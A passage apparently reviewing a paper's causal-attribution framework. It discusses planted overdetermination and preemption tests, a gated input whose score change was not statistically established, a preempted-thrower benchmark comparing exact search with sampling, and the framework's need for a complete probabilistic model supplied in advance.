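The framework's tests included planted cases of overdetermination and preemption. In one model, part of the outcome was the larger of two inputs, so either could keep it high. Another input counted only when a gate was open, and the paper treats the closed gate as preemption. Ten checks on the scores came out as expected, including one that the larger of the two inputs scored higher.

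Two further claims failed, both about the input behind the gate. Its score, measured relative to an irrelevant variable, was 0.112 with the gate closed and 0.250 with it open. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.081 to 0.365, so 20,000 samples were not enough to establish that the score rose when the gate opened. A closed gate also stops the input from contributing at all, whereas the purge was under way until the drop preempted it.

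A larger test resembles the purge more closely. It has many pairs of throwers, and in each pair the second person's stone counts only if the first person did not throw. Within an hour, exact search handled at most 17 variables, while sampling handled 73 to 145, depending on the settings. With the same number of samples, the method picked the right thrower 94.1% of the time when it held mediators fixed and 86.1% when it did not. The method only had to score the right thrower higher than the other, so the test doesn't show whether a preempted thrower gets a score near zero.

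This framework can handle continuous outcomes and chance, but it requires more than a log. The user must supply in advance a complete probabilistic model, the candidate causes, the variables that trials may hold fixed, and the probabilities of each choice. A wrong equation produces wrong scores without warning. The paper recommends allowing trials to hold fixed any variable that is neither a candidate nor the outcome, because leaving one out can hide a cause. In the purge example, leaving out P gives steps 3 and 9 the same score.
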